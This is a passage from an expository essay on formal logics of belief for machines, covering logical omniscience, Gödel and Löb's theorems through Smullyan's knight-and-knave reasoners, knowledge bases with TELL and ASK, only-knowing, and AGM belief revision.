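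Davis and Morgenstern apply a similar definition to a mercury thermometer. Under it, a device knows p if p is true whenever the device is in its present state. A thermometer that stands at 20 degrees Centigrade then knows that the room is warmer than 10 degrees and that any exposed ice in the room is melting. It also knows that four colours are enough for any planar map, because that is true wherever the mercury stands. It does not know that it is raining outside, because it is sometimes dry when the mercury stands at 20. This definition is a special case of the possible-worlds one, with moments of time as the worlds. Its result about the rain is sensible, but its result about maps is an artefact, because nothing in the thermometer has anything to do with maps.

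Omniscience also requires a lot of computation from a machine that has to work out its beliefs. Davis and Morgenstern point out that deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises is co-NP-complete even in propositional logic, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They still keep closure as an idealisation. It is often the simplest one available, and they call dropping it "a much harder nut to crack" than dropping the axioms about an agent's knowledge of its own knowledge.

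### Replies to omniscience and their costs

Hector Levesque proposed in 1984 that the possible-worlds definition should apply only to implicit beliefs. He distinguished these from explicit beliefs, which the agent actively holds. Implicit beliefs include everything that would have to be true if the explicit beliefs were. An agent that explicitly believes it is raining implicitly believes that it is raining or cold, even if the agent has never considered that disjunction. Omniscience is acceptable for implicit belief, but predicting what the agent will say or do requires knowing its explicit beliefs, which the possible-worlds definition no longer covers.

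In 1987, Fagin and Halpern tried to fill the gap by giving each world a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly believes p if it implicitly believes p and is aware of p. An agent that has never considered the temperature can believe that it is raining without explicitly believing that it is raining or cold. Galema points out that such an agent still cannot have inconsistent explicit beliefs, because every explicit belief must be true at all the accessible worlds and the model always has at least one.

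Parikh has a more damaging objection. Mathematicians do not know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, is true. If it is true, it is necessarily true, so it holds at every possible world. Mathematicians are also aware of it, so by the awareness definition they would know it. If the conjecture is false, they would know that it is false. Many of them are confident of the conjecture without being certain, and an all-or-nothing model cannot represent that state either.

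Hintikka suggested admitting impossible worlds, where some logical truths are false. An agent that considers such a world possible does not believe those truths. According to Galema, Vardi replied that this does not necessarily remove omniscience, because the agent may still believe every consequence of its beliefs under the non-standard logic that governs the enlarged set of worlds.

*A Deduction Model of Belief* (Konolige, 1986) defines belief through deduction instead of possible worlds. An agent has a base set of sentences and its own deduction rules, which may be incomplete, and it believes whatever it can derive from the base with those rules. Suppose the base contains "if it is raining, the pavement is wet" and "the pavement is not wet", and the agent's only rule is modus ponens. It will never conclude that it is not raining, though this follows from the two sentences. Anyone using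 the model therefore has to find out which rules the agent has. The agent draws every conclusion its rules permit, however long the derivation, so it is still a perfect reasoner within a weaker logic.

Recent work also starts from a stock of sentences, and some of it lets the agent give up beliefs. Galema builds on a model by Gogoladze (2016) in which an agent computes its explicit beliefs from a set of evidence. Suppose one colleague says it is raining and another says it is not. Until the agent notices the conflict, it believes both. Once it notices, its evidence includes a contradiction, and it looks for the largest parts of the evidence that leave out the contradiction and are closed under modus ponens within the evidence. There are two such parts, one with the first colleague's report and one with the second's. The agent believes only what the two parts share, so it gives up both beliefs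 about the rain.

Galema adds a justification term to each piece of evidence, a label that records how the agent obtained it. If s justifies "if p then q" and t justifies p, then the compound term s·t justifies q. When the agent reaches a contradiction, the contradiction's label shows which pieces of evidence led to it. Galema gives axioms for a logic of this kind and proves them complete for finite models. To do so he had to change the mechanism, and he concedes that the changes show signs of undesirable behaviour, given his aims for the model.

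Parikh thinks it is wrong to start by adjusting an omniscient logic, because we first need a criterion for what someone believes. His criterion is the choices an agent makes, including which sentences to assent to. Someone who takes an umbrella to avoid getting wet believes, roughly, that it is raining. His account of how beliefs change resembles McCarthy's, in that an agent's beliefs may change when it observes an event, hears a sentence or makes a deduction.

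Parikh uses an example to show what someone can learn by deduction. Jane is about to leave a building without an umbrella when she remembers that Jack came in with a wet one. She concludes that it must be raining and takes an umbrella. She had seen Jack's umbrella earlier but drew no conclusion then, perhaps because she was on the telephone. She gets no new information from outside, but she does need a premise such as "if Jack's umbrella is wet, it is raining". If she already had that premise, the deduction changed her behaviour without ruling out any new possibilities.

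To allow for this, Parikh defines two notions of belief. In the first, an agent believes p if p is true at every relevant world where its current plan can succeed. A dog that digs for a bone believes in this sense that there is a bone where it is digging. Such beliefs are closed under logical consequence within a single plan, so the dog is logically omniscient in this limited sense, even though it has no language. The second notion applies to language users, who have a finite stock of sentences and procedures for finding out, within the limits of their resources, whether a further sentence follows. An agent believes p in this sense if, when it reaches a point in its plan that calls for one action if p is true and another if not, it takes the first. These beliefs need not be closed under logical consequence.

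The drawback of Parikh's second notion is that it provides no general law about which consequences an agent believes. He says that the answer depends less on any objective distance between premise and conclusion than on what we know of the agent's habits. For example, a woman rings her husband to say that she has a doctor's appointment at 2:30. She has to judge from knowing him whether he will realise that she cannot pick up their daughter at 3.

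## A machine that considers its own consistency

An agent with beliefs about its own beliefs can ask whether those beliefs are consistent. When a machine reasons in a formal theory and asks whether that theory is consistent, the true answer may be neither a theorem of the theory nor contingent.

The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a theory whose non-logical axioms describe the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Kurt Gödel found a way to state PA's consistency, which seems to be a fact about derivations, as a fact about numbers. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the method in his lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency*. Each sentence and derivation gets a code number. A computer can check whether one number codes a derivation of the sentence that another number codes, and the language of arithmetic has a formula for any relation that a computer can check. "PA is consistent"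 then becomes "no number codes a derivation of '0 is not equal to 0'". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which he announced in 1931, implies that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove this sentence. The same holds for any stronger theory with a mechanically checkable list of axioms.

If PA is consistent, it is necessarily consistent, because whether a contradiction follows from a fixed list of axioms doesn't vary from one possible situation to another. So a machine that finds it can't prove that PA is consistent should not conclude that PA's consistency is contingent.

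The mistake is tempting because "PA is consistent" isn't a logical truth, so it is false in some structures. If PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, so adding "PA is inconsistent" to its axioms produces no contradiction, and the enlarged theory has models. In those models "number" also applies to objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and the rest, and one of these extra objects counts as the code of a derivation of a contradiction, though it encodes no actual derivation. Like the sentence about widows, "PA is consistent" is false in some structures but in no possible situation, because no possible situation contains an actual derivation of a contradiction from PA.

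### A conceited reasoner

Smullyan approaches the theorem in *Forever Undecided* by dropping one word from the statement that no native could make. A native can tell the visitor the new version, "You will never believe that I am a knight." A visitor who believes the rules of the island will then believe "k if and only if I will never believe k", where k is again "the native is a knight". What happens next depends on what the visitor believes about himself.

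Suppose first that the visitor never believes anything false. If the native were a knave, his statement would be false, so the visitor would believe that he was a knight, and would be wrong. So the native is a knight. The visitor knows as much logic as we do, so it seems that he would also reach this conclusion and make the native's statement false. But our argument assumed that the visitor is always accurate, and nobody has told him that he is.

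Smullyan then drops the assumption that the visitor is accurate and supposes only that he believes he is. For every p, this visitor believes "if I believe p, then p is true". Smullyan calls him conceited. He needs only the logic of a type 1 reasoner to argue as follows:

1. If the native is a knave, his statement is false, so I will believe that he is a knight.
2. If I believe that he is a knight, he is one, because I make no mistakes.
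3. So if he is a knave, he is a knight. Therefore he is a knight.

The visitor now believes k, which makes the native's statement false. If the rules of the island hold, the native is a knave and the visitor's belief is false. If they don't hold, the visitor still has a false belief, because he has decided that the native is a knight, infers that the native spoke truly, and so believes that he does not believe k.

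Smullyan calls a reasoner peculiar if he believes some p and also believes that he doesn't believe p. Smullyan doubts that a person could be in this state, but it involves no logical contradiction, since the native could have been a knight without the visitor believing it. The visitor's mistake was step 2, for which he had no evidence. He would not have reached the conclusion if he had left open whether he would be right about this native.

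### A reasoner who believes he is consistent

To believe that one is consistent is much less conceited, because a consistent reasoner can be wrong about the weather every day. Smullyan shows that even this belief can be ruinous if the reasoner knows enough about himself. A reasoner of type 4 meets the conditions for type 1 and three more:

1. He believes every instance of the distribution axiom about his own beliefs.
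2. Whenever he believes p, he also believes that he believes p.
3. He believes that condition 2 is true of him.

Such a reasoner knows that he is of type 4. Anything that we can prove about all type 4 reasoners by propositional logic, he can therefore prove about himself. Suppose he believes the rules of the island, believes that he is and will remain consistent, and hears the native say "You will never believe that I am a knight." He reasons:

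1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, which is that I don't believe he is a knight.
2. I will also believe that I do believe it, because I am aware of my beliefs.
3. So if I ever believe that he is a knight, I will be inconsistent.
4. I will never be inconsistent, so I will never believe that he is a knight.
5. That is what he said, so he is a knight.
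6. Now I believe that he is a knight. He said I never would, so he is not a knight.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other, so by closure he now believes everything. Any type 4 reasoner who believes the rules can take steps 1 to 3 without becoming inconsistent. The inconsistency comes from step 4, where he uses his belief in his own consistency. That belief may have been true until he drew conclusions from it.

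Smullyan sees no general reason why a type 4 reasoner shouldn't believe in his own consistency. This belief makes him inconsistent only if he also believes something of the form "p if and only if I will never believe p". On the island, that second belief is contingent. He gained it by listening to a native and could have avoided it by doubting the rules. In arithmetic, such a biconditional can't be avoided, because Gödel constructed a sentence g for which "g if and only if g is not provable in PA" is a theorem of PA. If PA is consistent, g itself is not a theorem.

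The rest of the argument carries over once "provable in PA" replaces "believed":

| The reasoner | Peano Arithmetic |
|---|---|
| If he believes p, he believes that he believes p | If p is a theorem, so is "p is provable" |
| He believes the distribution axiom | "If p and 'if p then q' are provable, q is provable" is a theorem |
| He believes "if I believe p, I will believe that I believe p" | "If p is provable, it is provable that p is provable" is a theorem |
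| He hears the native and believes the rules | Gödel's construction supplies g |
| If he believes that he is consistent, he is inconsistent | If "PA is consistent" is a theorem, PA is inconsistent |

The third row takes the most work to establish for PA. According to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, the details fill about a dozen pages.

Smullyan quotes a popular writer who took the theorem to mean that we can never know that arithmetic is consistent, and calls this "sheer nonsense". Mathematicians can prove that PA is consistent, but not within PA. A proof within PA would be no reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the one that expresses its own consistency.

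PA doesn't prove that it is inconsistent either, given that its theorems are true. In a later chapter of *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan describes the corresponding reasoner, who is consistent and believes that he believes something only if he does. If he also meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, he can never decide whether he is consistent. By contrast, a machine that used PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" would believe that it was inconsistent. This belief would necessarily be false, but the machine would never derive a contradiction from it.

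### Löb's theorem

In 1955 Martin Löb proved a more general result. For any sentence A, if a theory such as PA proves "if A is provable, then A", it also proves A. Together, the conditionals of this form state that whatever PA proves is true. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove all of them, because it would then prove every sentence.

The patient with rheumatism, who took his doctor's word that the baths will work if he believes they will, shows how this applies to a reasoner of type 4. He has no evidence that they will work, and doesn't see how he could come to believe it. Then a native tells him, "If you ever believe that I'm a knight, then the cure will work." The patient reasons:

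1. Suppose I come to believe that he is a knight. Then I will believe what he said, and I will believe that I believe he is a knight. From these I will conclude that the cure will work.
2. If I believe that the cure will work, it will, as my doctor told me. So if I ever believe that the native is a knight, the cure will work.
3. That is exactly what he said, so he is a knight.
4. I now believe that he is a knight. By step 2, the cure will work.

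If the doctor was right, the cure does work. The patient derived his contingent conclusion from two contingent premises, the doctor's conditional and the biconditional he got from the native. In PA, Gödel's construction supplies the biconditional instead of a native, so the counterpart of the doctor's conditional is the only premise needed.

The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. "I don't believe that 0 = 1" implies "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. If Löb's theorem applies to a reasoner that believes the first sentence, the reasoner also believes the second, and so comes to believe that 0 = 1.

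Smullyan calls a reasoner modest if he believes "if I believe p, then p is true" only when he already believes p. If PA is consistent, a machine that reasons in PA must be modest in this way about its proofs. For example, it can't prove "if I can prove Goldbach's conjecture, the conjecture is true" unless it can prove the conjecture.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) examines KD45, a standard logic of belief that adds to K the consistency axiom and two axioms about the agent's awareness of what it does and doesn't believe. By necessitation, the agent believes that it is consistent. If the language also contains the self-referring sentences that Löb's proof requires, the agent believes a contradiction. KD45 as logicians usually state it has no such sentences, so it avoids this problem.

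Ahrenbach replies that people can reason about self-referring sentences, so a logic for agents like us should allow them. He adds that many of these logics already include common knowledge, which he describes as a sentence of the form "p, and everybody knows this sentence". This example doesn't support his conclusion, because logics of common knowledge have ordinary possible-worlds models and therefore don't lead to contradictions. But his conclusion does apply to a machine that can do arithmetic and represent its own beliefs as coded sentences.

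### How a machine could come to trust itself

A machine that reasons in PA could add "PA is consistent" to its axioms. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, Gödel said that anyone who perceives with certainty that certain axioms are correct must also perceive that they are consistent, an insight that can't be derived from those axioms. The enlarged theory proves PA's consistency but not its own, so the machine needs another axiom, and then another. It could combine this infinite series into one theory, but that theory would still have a checkable list of axioms, so Gödel's theorem would apply again. A proof in a stronger theory also wouldn't reassure someone who doubted PA, because if PA is inconsistent, so is every theory that contains it.

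The machine could instead consult its record. If it has derived ten million theorems without reaching a contradiction, it has some evidence that PA is consistent. Its belief would then rest on observation, even though PA's consistency is not contingent. The belief could also be wrong, because the shortest derivation of a contradiction might be longer than any the machine has tried. The machine could also rely on testimony and take a logician's word for it, as the patient took his doctor's.

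Smullyan's version of Gödel's theorem covers everything a reasoner believes, whatever his reasons, so it applies even to beliefs based on induction or testimony, which are not proofs in PA. In one problem in *Forever Undecided*, a native tells a type 4 reasoner, "You will believe that I am a knave" and "You will always be consistent." The reasoner first supposes that the native is a knave. The second statement would then be false, so the reasoner would become inconsistent and believe everything, including that the native is a knave. That would make the first statement true, which is impossible for a knave. The reasoner concludes that the native is a knight, and therefore that he will believe the native is a knave. Since he also believes the native is a knight, he concludes that he will be inconsistent. This contradicts the native's second statement, which he now believes because a knight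 made it.

Whether a machine can accept an assurance of consistency without contradiction depends on which beliefs the assurance covers. It can accept a logician's word that PA is consistent, provided that PA is consistent and the logician is talking only about what follows from PA's axioms. But a machine will become inconsistent if it believes that all its beliefs are consistent, including that very belief, and it also reasons as a type 4 reasoner does and can construct the self-referring sentence. Smullyan's argument does not cover a machine that merely has a high credence in its own consistency, because step 4 requires an outright belief.

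Some people conclude that a machine should hold the belief in its own soundness outside its formal system. A system is sound if everything it proves is true on the intended interpretation. On this proposal, the system's sentences describe the world but not the interpretation that connects them with it. The machine trusts its system by using it and acting on the results, much as a chess program follows the rules it was given without a further rule that these are the correct rules of chess. The machine could also accept another program's proofs in the same system on the same grounds as its own.

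The objection is that this only restates the problem. If the outside belief affects which conclusions the machine accepts, the machine is now using a larger system, made up of the original one and the belief. It trusts the original system but has no corresponding belief about the larger one. If the belief has no effect, the machine reasons exactly as it did before. It could already check a particular proof and accept the conclusion, since Löb's theorem doesn't prevent that. The difficulty was to justify accepting proofs it had not yet seen, which it must do to rely on its own future reasoning or another program's.

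I find the objection convincing against the claim that the problem disappears. The proposed machine is still coherent. It uses PA for its proofs and believes that PA is sound, but it lacks a general guarantee for everything it believes.

### The Lucas argument

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's results show the human mind to be more than a machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose later defended arguments of the same kind. The argument uses Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent theory with a checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic leaves some sentence unproved and unrefuted. In outline, it runs:

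1. Let S be the set of mathematical sentences that I accept, including the axioms of PA, and let S⁺ be everything that follows from S.
2. Suppose that my mind is equivalent to a computer program. Then a program could list S, so Gödel's theorem applies to S⁺, and there is a true sentence G that S⁺ does not contain.
3. By following Gödel's reasoning, I can see that G is true.
4. So I accept G, which means that S⁺ contains G after all. This contradicts step 2, so my mind is not equivalent to a program.

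Step 3 leaves out the condition that S⁺ is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true under that condition, and a machine can follow that reasoning too. To conclude that G is true, I must also believe that the condition holds. *The Unprovability of Consistency* adds that a general belief such as "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" would not be enough. I would also have to know that my mathematical beliefs are exactly the sentences in S. That is a contingent fact about me, and I might not know it. So my mind could be equivalent to a program I cannot identify.

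In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, Schwarz also doubts that we can reason coherently about our own mathematical knowledge in the way the argument requires. He adds to arithmetic a symbol for "I know" and the principle that whatever I know is true. Gödel's method then yields a sentence H that is provably equivalent to "I do not know H". If I knew H, it would be true, and so I would not know it. Therefore I don't know H, and since that is equivalent to H, H is true. I have just proved H from premises that I seem to know, so I ought to know it, yet the proof shows that I don't. This is the Knower Paradox, and it does not assume that my mind is a machine. Schwarz thinks the easiest way out is to deny that I can come to know H by going through its proof. Step 3 of Lucas's argument relies on a very similar assumption about G.

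Schwarz also argues that nobody can consistently believe that his own mathematical beliefs are consistent. He applies Löb's theorem to everything that follows in PA from the sentences a person believes. A commenter objected that "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is not a mathematical sentence. Someone whose only mathematical belief is that 0 = 0 can believe that his mathematical beliefs are consistent without believing the long arithmetical formula that expresses this. Schwarz accepted that his argument had a gap, but he still suspects that there is a real paradox.

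Lucas's argument also treats a machine's mathematical beliefs as the theorems of a single theory. A machine that proves theorems in PA and believes a logician who says that PA is consistent can derive PA's Gödel sentence g, which PA cannot prove. Lucas could answer that the machine's enlarged set of beliefs has a new Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot derive. That is correct if the enlarged set is consistent and a program can list it. But a person who claims to see that the new sentence is true again needs grounds for thinking that the enlarged set is consistent.

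Smullyan's *Forever Undecided* has a puzzle about Paul, a reasoner who never believes anything false. A native of the island says, "Paul will never believe that I'm a knight." If Paul believed the native was a knight, the statement would be false and Paul would be mistaken. So Paul never believes it, which makes the statement true and the native a knight. We can believe this, but Paul can't. However, a native could make the same remark about any of us. If we were always accurate and Paul knew it, he could work out that the native was a knight, but we could never believe it.

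## A knowledge base that is told facts

Paul and the other reasoners on the island get their contingent premises from whoever speaks to them. A knowledge base is a program designed to work this way. Its users state facts, and it answers questions about what follows from them. The idea goes back to the Advice Taker, which McCarthy proposed in 1959. Schwering's *Reasoning about (Lack of) Knowledge* describes it as a program that people would improve by making statements to it. Levesque and Lakemeyer (2022), in *The Logic of Knowledge Bases (Second Edition)*, explain that users tell such a system what it needs to know and expect it to infer the rest, instead of programming it for specific tasks.

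### TELL and ASK

In 1984 Levesque proposed defining a knowledge base by the operations its users can perform on it, regardless of how the program stores its information. *Using Dempster-Shafer Theory in Knowledge Representation* (2013) lists query, update and initialisation as typical operations. They are easy to state in terms of possible worlds. Let W be the set of worlds that the knowledge base has not ruled out.

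1. EMPTY puts every world into W.
2. TELL takes a sentence p and removes from W every world where p is false.
3. ASK takes a sentence p and answers yes if p is true at every world still in W. Otherwise it answers no.

The base believes p if ASK answers yes to p. If ASK answers no to "it is raining", the base may believe that it is not raining, or it may believe neither. To find out which, the user must also ask about "it is not raining". If both answers are no, W contains both rainy and dry worlds.

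A real program stores sentences, since a list of worlds would soon be too long. Schwering writes that the stored sentences completely characterise what the agent knows. W is then the set of worlds where all these sentences are true, and ASK answers yes to exactly their logical consequences, so the knowledge base is logically omniscient.

Take three atoms, "it is raining", "it is cold" and "it is windy", which give eight worlds. Starting from EMPTY, a user tells the base three things in turn:

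1. If it is windy, it is raining or cold.
2. If it is not windy, it is raining or cold.
3. It is not cold.

TELL 1 removes the world that is windy, dry and warm. TELL 2 removes the one that is calm, dry and warm. TELL 3 removes the four cold worlds, which leaves two rainy worlds, one windy and one calm.

| Question to ASK | EMPTY (8 worlds) | After TELL 1 (7) | After TELL 2 (6) | After TELL 3 (2) |
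|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it raining or not raining? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Is it raining or cold? | no | no | yes | yes |
| Is it raining? | no | no | no | yes |
| Is it windy? | no | no | no | no |
| Do I not know whether it is raining? | yes | yes | yes | no |

In the first four rows, the base follows the rules of deduction and starts with no beliefs about the weather except tautologies. But in the last row, it starts with a belief that is not a logical truth and loses that belief when it learns more.

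### What the empty base believes about itself

The last question uses the word "know", so the base needs a rule for it. Levesque speaks of knowledge, but the base can be wrong, and Halpern and Lakemeyer (2018), in *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, invite the reader to substitute "believe". "I believe p" is true if p is true at every world in W. "I don't know whether p" means that I believe neither p nor its negation.

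At EMPTY, W contains both rainy and dry worlds, so "I don't know whether it is raining" is true. Its truth depends on the whole set, not on the weather at any one world, so it is true at every world in W and ASK returns yes. After TELL 3, the same sentence is false at every world in W. Since it can be true or false, it is contingent, yet the base believed it before users had told it anything.

This is consistent with the proof that a machine without premises can derive only tautologies, because that proof covers only sentences the machine derives by sound rules. ASK reaches this sentence by inspecting W and finding both kinds of world there, not by deriving it. That W contains both is a contingent fact about the base, and it would have been false if someone had already told the base that it was raining. The base needs only access to its own state to discover this fact, not information about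 the weather.

*Using Dempster-Shafer Theory in Knowledge Representation* describes an empty knowledge base as one where "nothing is believed except the valid sentences". This is right for a language that describes only the world. If the language also includes "I believe", the empty base also believes, for each contingent sentence about the world, that it doesn't know whether that sentence is true.

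TELL can remove a belief about ignorance but never a belief about the weather, because a sentence about the weather that is true throughout W is also true throughout any subset of W. Logicians call reasoning monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion, and nonmonotonic otherwise. The base's reasoning about the world is therefore monotonic, but its reasoning about its own beliefs is not.

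### Only-knowing

If someone tells a knowledge base that it is raining, we can't derive in K that the base doesn't believe it is cold, because someone may have told it that too. Under the usual axiom of negative introspection, if the base doesn't believe p, it believes that it doesn't believe p, but the axiom doesn't determine whether the base believes p.

In *All I Know*, Levesque extended a logic of belief to express that a proposition is all an agent believes. An agent only-knows p if W, the set of worlds it considers possible, contains exactly the worlds where p is true. "All I know is that it is raining" therefore implies "I don't know whether it is cold". According to *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010), any set of worlds can be an agent's state in this logic, so any sentence about the world can be all that an agent knows.

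Halpern and Lakemeyer set out the logic with two symbols. L*p* means that *p* is true at every world in W, the set of worlds the agent has left open, so L is ordinary belief. N*p* means that *p* is true at every world outside W, which the agent has ruled out. The agent only-knows *p* if L*p* and N(not *p*) both hold, meaning that *p* is true at all the worlds it has left open and false at all the worlds it has ruled out.

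We can use these symbols to derive that the empty knowledge base believes it is ignorant. All it knows is a tautology, so it has ruled out no worlds.

1. Since there are no ruled-out worlds, "it is raining" is true at all of them. So N(it is raining) holds.
2. An axiom of the logic says that if N*p* holds and "not *p*" is a consistent sentence about the world, then the agent does not believe p. The reason is that p is false at some world, and this world can't be among those ruled out, so the agent has left it open. "It is not raining" is consistent. The base therefore doesn't believe that it is raining.
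3. By the same steps, it doesn't believe that it is not raining.
4. Another axiom says that the agent believes every truth about what it does and doesn't believe. So the base believes that it doesn't know whether it is raining.

"If all I know is a tautology, I don't know whether it is raining" is a theorem of Levesque's logic and can be proved without non-logical axioms. Its "if" part is contingent, and the knowledge base satisfies it only because nobody has told it anything yet.

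Step 2 requires more than ordinary deduction, because the machine must establish that a sentence is consistent before it can use the axiom. A program can always check this in propositional logic, if necessary with a truth table, but no program can check it in every case in first-order logic, which has "all" and "some". Halpern and Lakemeyer add that Levesque's proof theory for the first-order version turned out to be incomplete.

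### From ignorance to a belief about the weather

In *Semantical Considerations on Nonmonotonic Logic* (1985), Robert Moore explained why he believed that he had no elder brother. He inferred it from knowing of no elder brother and believing that he would know if he had one. His parents had not told him so, and he had not gathered evidence. Moore called the logic of such inferences autoepistemic.

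A user can give a knowledge base the same kind of premise. Suppose a weather service reports all rain to the base, and the user tells the empty base "If it is raining, I believe it is raining", where "I" is the base. TELL removes the worlds where this sentence is false. The base does not yet believe that it is raining, so these are all the rainy worlds. Only dry worlds remain, so the base now believes that it is not raining.

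The user could have achieved the same effect by saying "It is not raining". This illustrates a general result that Motta (2002), in *The Logic of Knowledge Bases*, reports from the first edition of Levesque and Lakemeyer's book: ordinary first-order sentences are always enough for TELL and ASK, without any symbol for belief. The base got its belief about the weather from a contingent premise about the weather service, so the belief may be false if the service fails.

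Suppose the service then reports rain. TELL removes the dry worlds too, and none are left, even though "It is raining" and "If it is raining, I believe it is raining" don't contradict each other. This happens because TELL interpreted "I believe" using the state the base was in when it was told the conditional, and permanently removed the rainy worlds.

Moore's logic avoids this by starting again from the complete list of premises. The beliefs must form what Moore called a stable expansion, a set that contains exactly the consequences of the premises together with "I believe p" for every p in the set and "I don't believe p" for every p outside it. With only the conditional as a premise, the expansion contains "I don't believe it is raining" and therefore "it is not raining". With the report of rain as a second premise, it contains "it is raining" and "I believe it is raining", and no longer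 contains "it is not raining". Levesque showed that the stable expansions of a premise correspond to the states, in his own approach, in which the premise is all the agent knows.

Some premises have two stable expansions. The patient in *Forever Undecided* believes that if he believes the mineral baths will work, they will. In one expansion he doesn't believe they will work, and in the other he does, but his only ground for the belief is the belief itself. Both expansions meet Moore's definition. Several logicians have found the second unacceptable and proposed stricter definitions that exclude it.

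### A belief machine that can refuse

Levesque's knowledge base believes whatever its users tell it about the world. It can fail to believe what it is told only when given a sentence about its own beliefs, such as "It is raining and you don't believe it".

Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, keep TELL and ASK but drop the possible worlds. Their belief machine has a set of internal states, one of which is the initial state. ASK takes a state and a sentence and must answer yes or no in finite time. TELL takes a state and a sentence and returns the next state, in which the machine may or may not believe the sentence. The machine can run any computation that meets these conditions.

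Kaplan and Schubert want "believes" to cover only what an agent can see without conscious effort. Most people who can say whether 12 is prime will also say they knew it all along, although they may never have considered it. They have to work out whether 97 is prime, and they don't claim to have believed the answer beforehand. On this view, an agent that reaches a conclusion by long reflection has changed its beliefs, and records the conclusion with a new TELL.

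The example machine stores a list of clauses. A clause is a sentence such as "it is raining or it is not cold", made of atoms and negated atoms joined by "or". To answer a question, ASK breaks it into clauses and checks whether each one is subsumed by a stored clause. In propositional logic, one clause subsumes another if all its parts occur in the other, so "it is raining" subsumes "it is raining or cold".

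Suppose a user tells Kaplan and Schubert's machine "it is raining or cold" and then "it is not cold". Levesque's base would now believe that it is raining. Kaplan and Schubert's machine, asked whether it is raining, answers no, since neither stored clause subsumes "it is raining". If the user then says "it is not raining", the machine checks that it doesn't believe the opposite and adds the new clause. Its three clauses are now inconsistent, but it doesn't detect this, and it doesn't believe everything as a result. For example, it still answers no when asked whether it is windy.

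The machine detects simple conflicts and resolves them in favour of the new sentence. If it has stored "it is raining" on Monday and "it is cold" on Tuesday, and a user says on Wednesday "it is not both raining and cold", it discards Monday's clause and still believes that it is cold, because its rule is to give up the older belief.

The knowledge base accepts or rejects a sentence based on its form, regardless of whether it is plausible. For example, it rejects "there is a town where it is raining" because its clauses cannot handle that use of "there is". Under this model, a designer could write a different TELL function that rejects implausible reports.

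The example also reverses the usual relation between logical truths and contingent beliefs, because the machine needs a contingent belief before it can hold a logical truth. Unless the conversion to clauses deals with tautologies separately, the machine initially has no stored clause that subsumes "it is raining or it is not raining", so it doesn't believe this. It does believe it once a user has said "it is raining".

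### When a new fact contradicts an old one

If a user tells Levesque's base that it is raining and later that it is not, no worlds remain in W and ASK answers yes to every query, as with the agent that accepted two conflicting announcements. Halpern and Lakemeyer deliberately allow this state, while *Knowledge And The Action Description Language A* classes it as inconsistent. TELL only removes worlds, so repairing the base requires another operation that puts some back.

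Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such operations, called AGM after their initials, in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). It represents an agent's beliefs as a logically closed set of sentences and defines three ways to change it. Expansion by p adds p and everything that follows from p together with the old beliefs, as TELL does. Contraction by p removes enough beliefs that the rest no longer imply p. Revision by p adds p and removes enough old beliefs that the rest don't contradict p.

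AGM does not give one recipe for revision. It sets conditions, called postulates, that any rational revision by p should meet. The six basic ones are:

1. The new set of beliefs is logically closed.
2. It contains p.
3. It contains nothing that expansion by p would not have produced.
4. If the old beliefs did not imply "not p", revision gives the same result as expansion.
5. The new set is consistent, unless p is itself a contradiction.
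6. If p and q are logically equivalent, revising by either gives the same result.

Two further postulates concern conjunctions. Under Postulate 2, an agent that follows AGM must accept every new sentence, even one that contradicts its existing beliefs, whereas a belief machine can refuse a report.

One way to revise by p is to contract by "not p" and then expand by p. Suppose the base believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the pavement is wet. It therefore believes that the pavement is wet, and only one of the four possible worlds (rain or no rain, with wet or dry pavement) remains open. A user now reports that the pavement is not wet. To stop believing that it is wet, the base must reopen at least one of the two worlds where the pavement is dry. Expanding by the report then removes the world where the pavement is wet.

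| World reopened by the contraction | Strongest belief after the contraction | Beliefs after the revision |
|---|---|---|
| raining, pavement dry | it is raining | it is raining and the pavement is not wet |
| not raining, pavement dry | it is raining if and only if the pavement is wet | it is not raining and the pavement is not wet |
| both | if the pavement is wet, it is raining | the pavement is not wet (no opinion about rain) |

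In the top row the base gives up the rule about pavements, perhaps because there is an awning. In the middle row it gives up the rain. All three revisions satisfy the six postulates, so logic alone doesn't determine which one to make. The agent also needs a ranking of its beliefs by how reluctant it is to give them up, which Gärdenfors and Makinson called epistemic entrenchment. Whether the report of rain or the rule about pavements should rank higher doesn't follow from the postulates. It depends on two contingent matters, how reliable the speaker is and how often the pavement stays dry.

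### The beliefs that contraction cannot remove

AGM has separate postulates for contraction, and two of them distinguish logical truths from all other beliefs. One requires the contracted set to be logically closed, which means it contains every logical truth. The other, called success, requires contraction by p to leave a set without p, unless p is a logical truth. The logical truths are therefore exactly the beliefs that no contraction can remove.

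A belief is contingent if contraction can remove it and logical if it can't, however the machine acquired it. Contraction can remove "the pavement is wet" even if the machine inferred it, but not "it is raining or it is not raining", even if a programmer typed it in.

The result depends on which consequence relation the theory uses, and AGM allows relations stronger than classical logic. If the designer counts "a female runs" as a consequence of "a widow runs", then "if a widow runs, a female runs" also cannot be removed, although it is not a logical truth. The result does not refute Quine's view that people could reject a law of logic, because AGM uses a fixed logic and has no operation for changing it.

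A third postulate for contraction, called recovery, is more controversial. Under recovery, an agent that gives up p and then adds p again gets back all its old beliefs. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objected with the example of someone who reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. When he learns that the book is a novel, he gives up the belief that she had any child. Later a reliable source tells him that she did have a child. Recovery then requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though his only source for this is a book he no longer trusts. The objection seems right, because whether he should restore the belief depends on where it came from, and a closed set of sentences doesn't record that.

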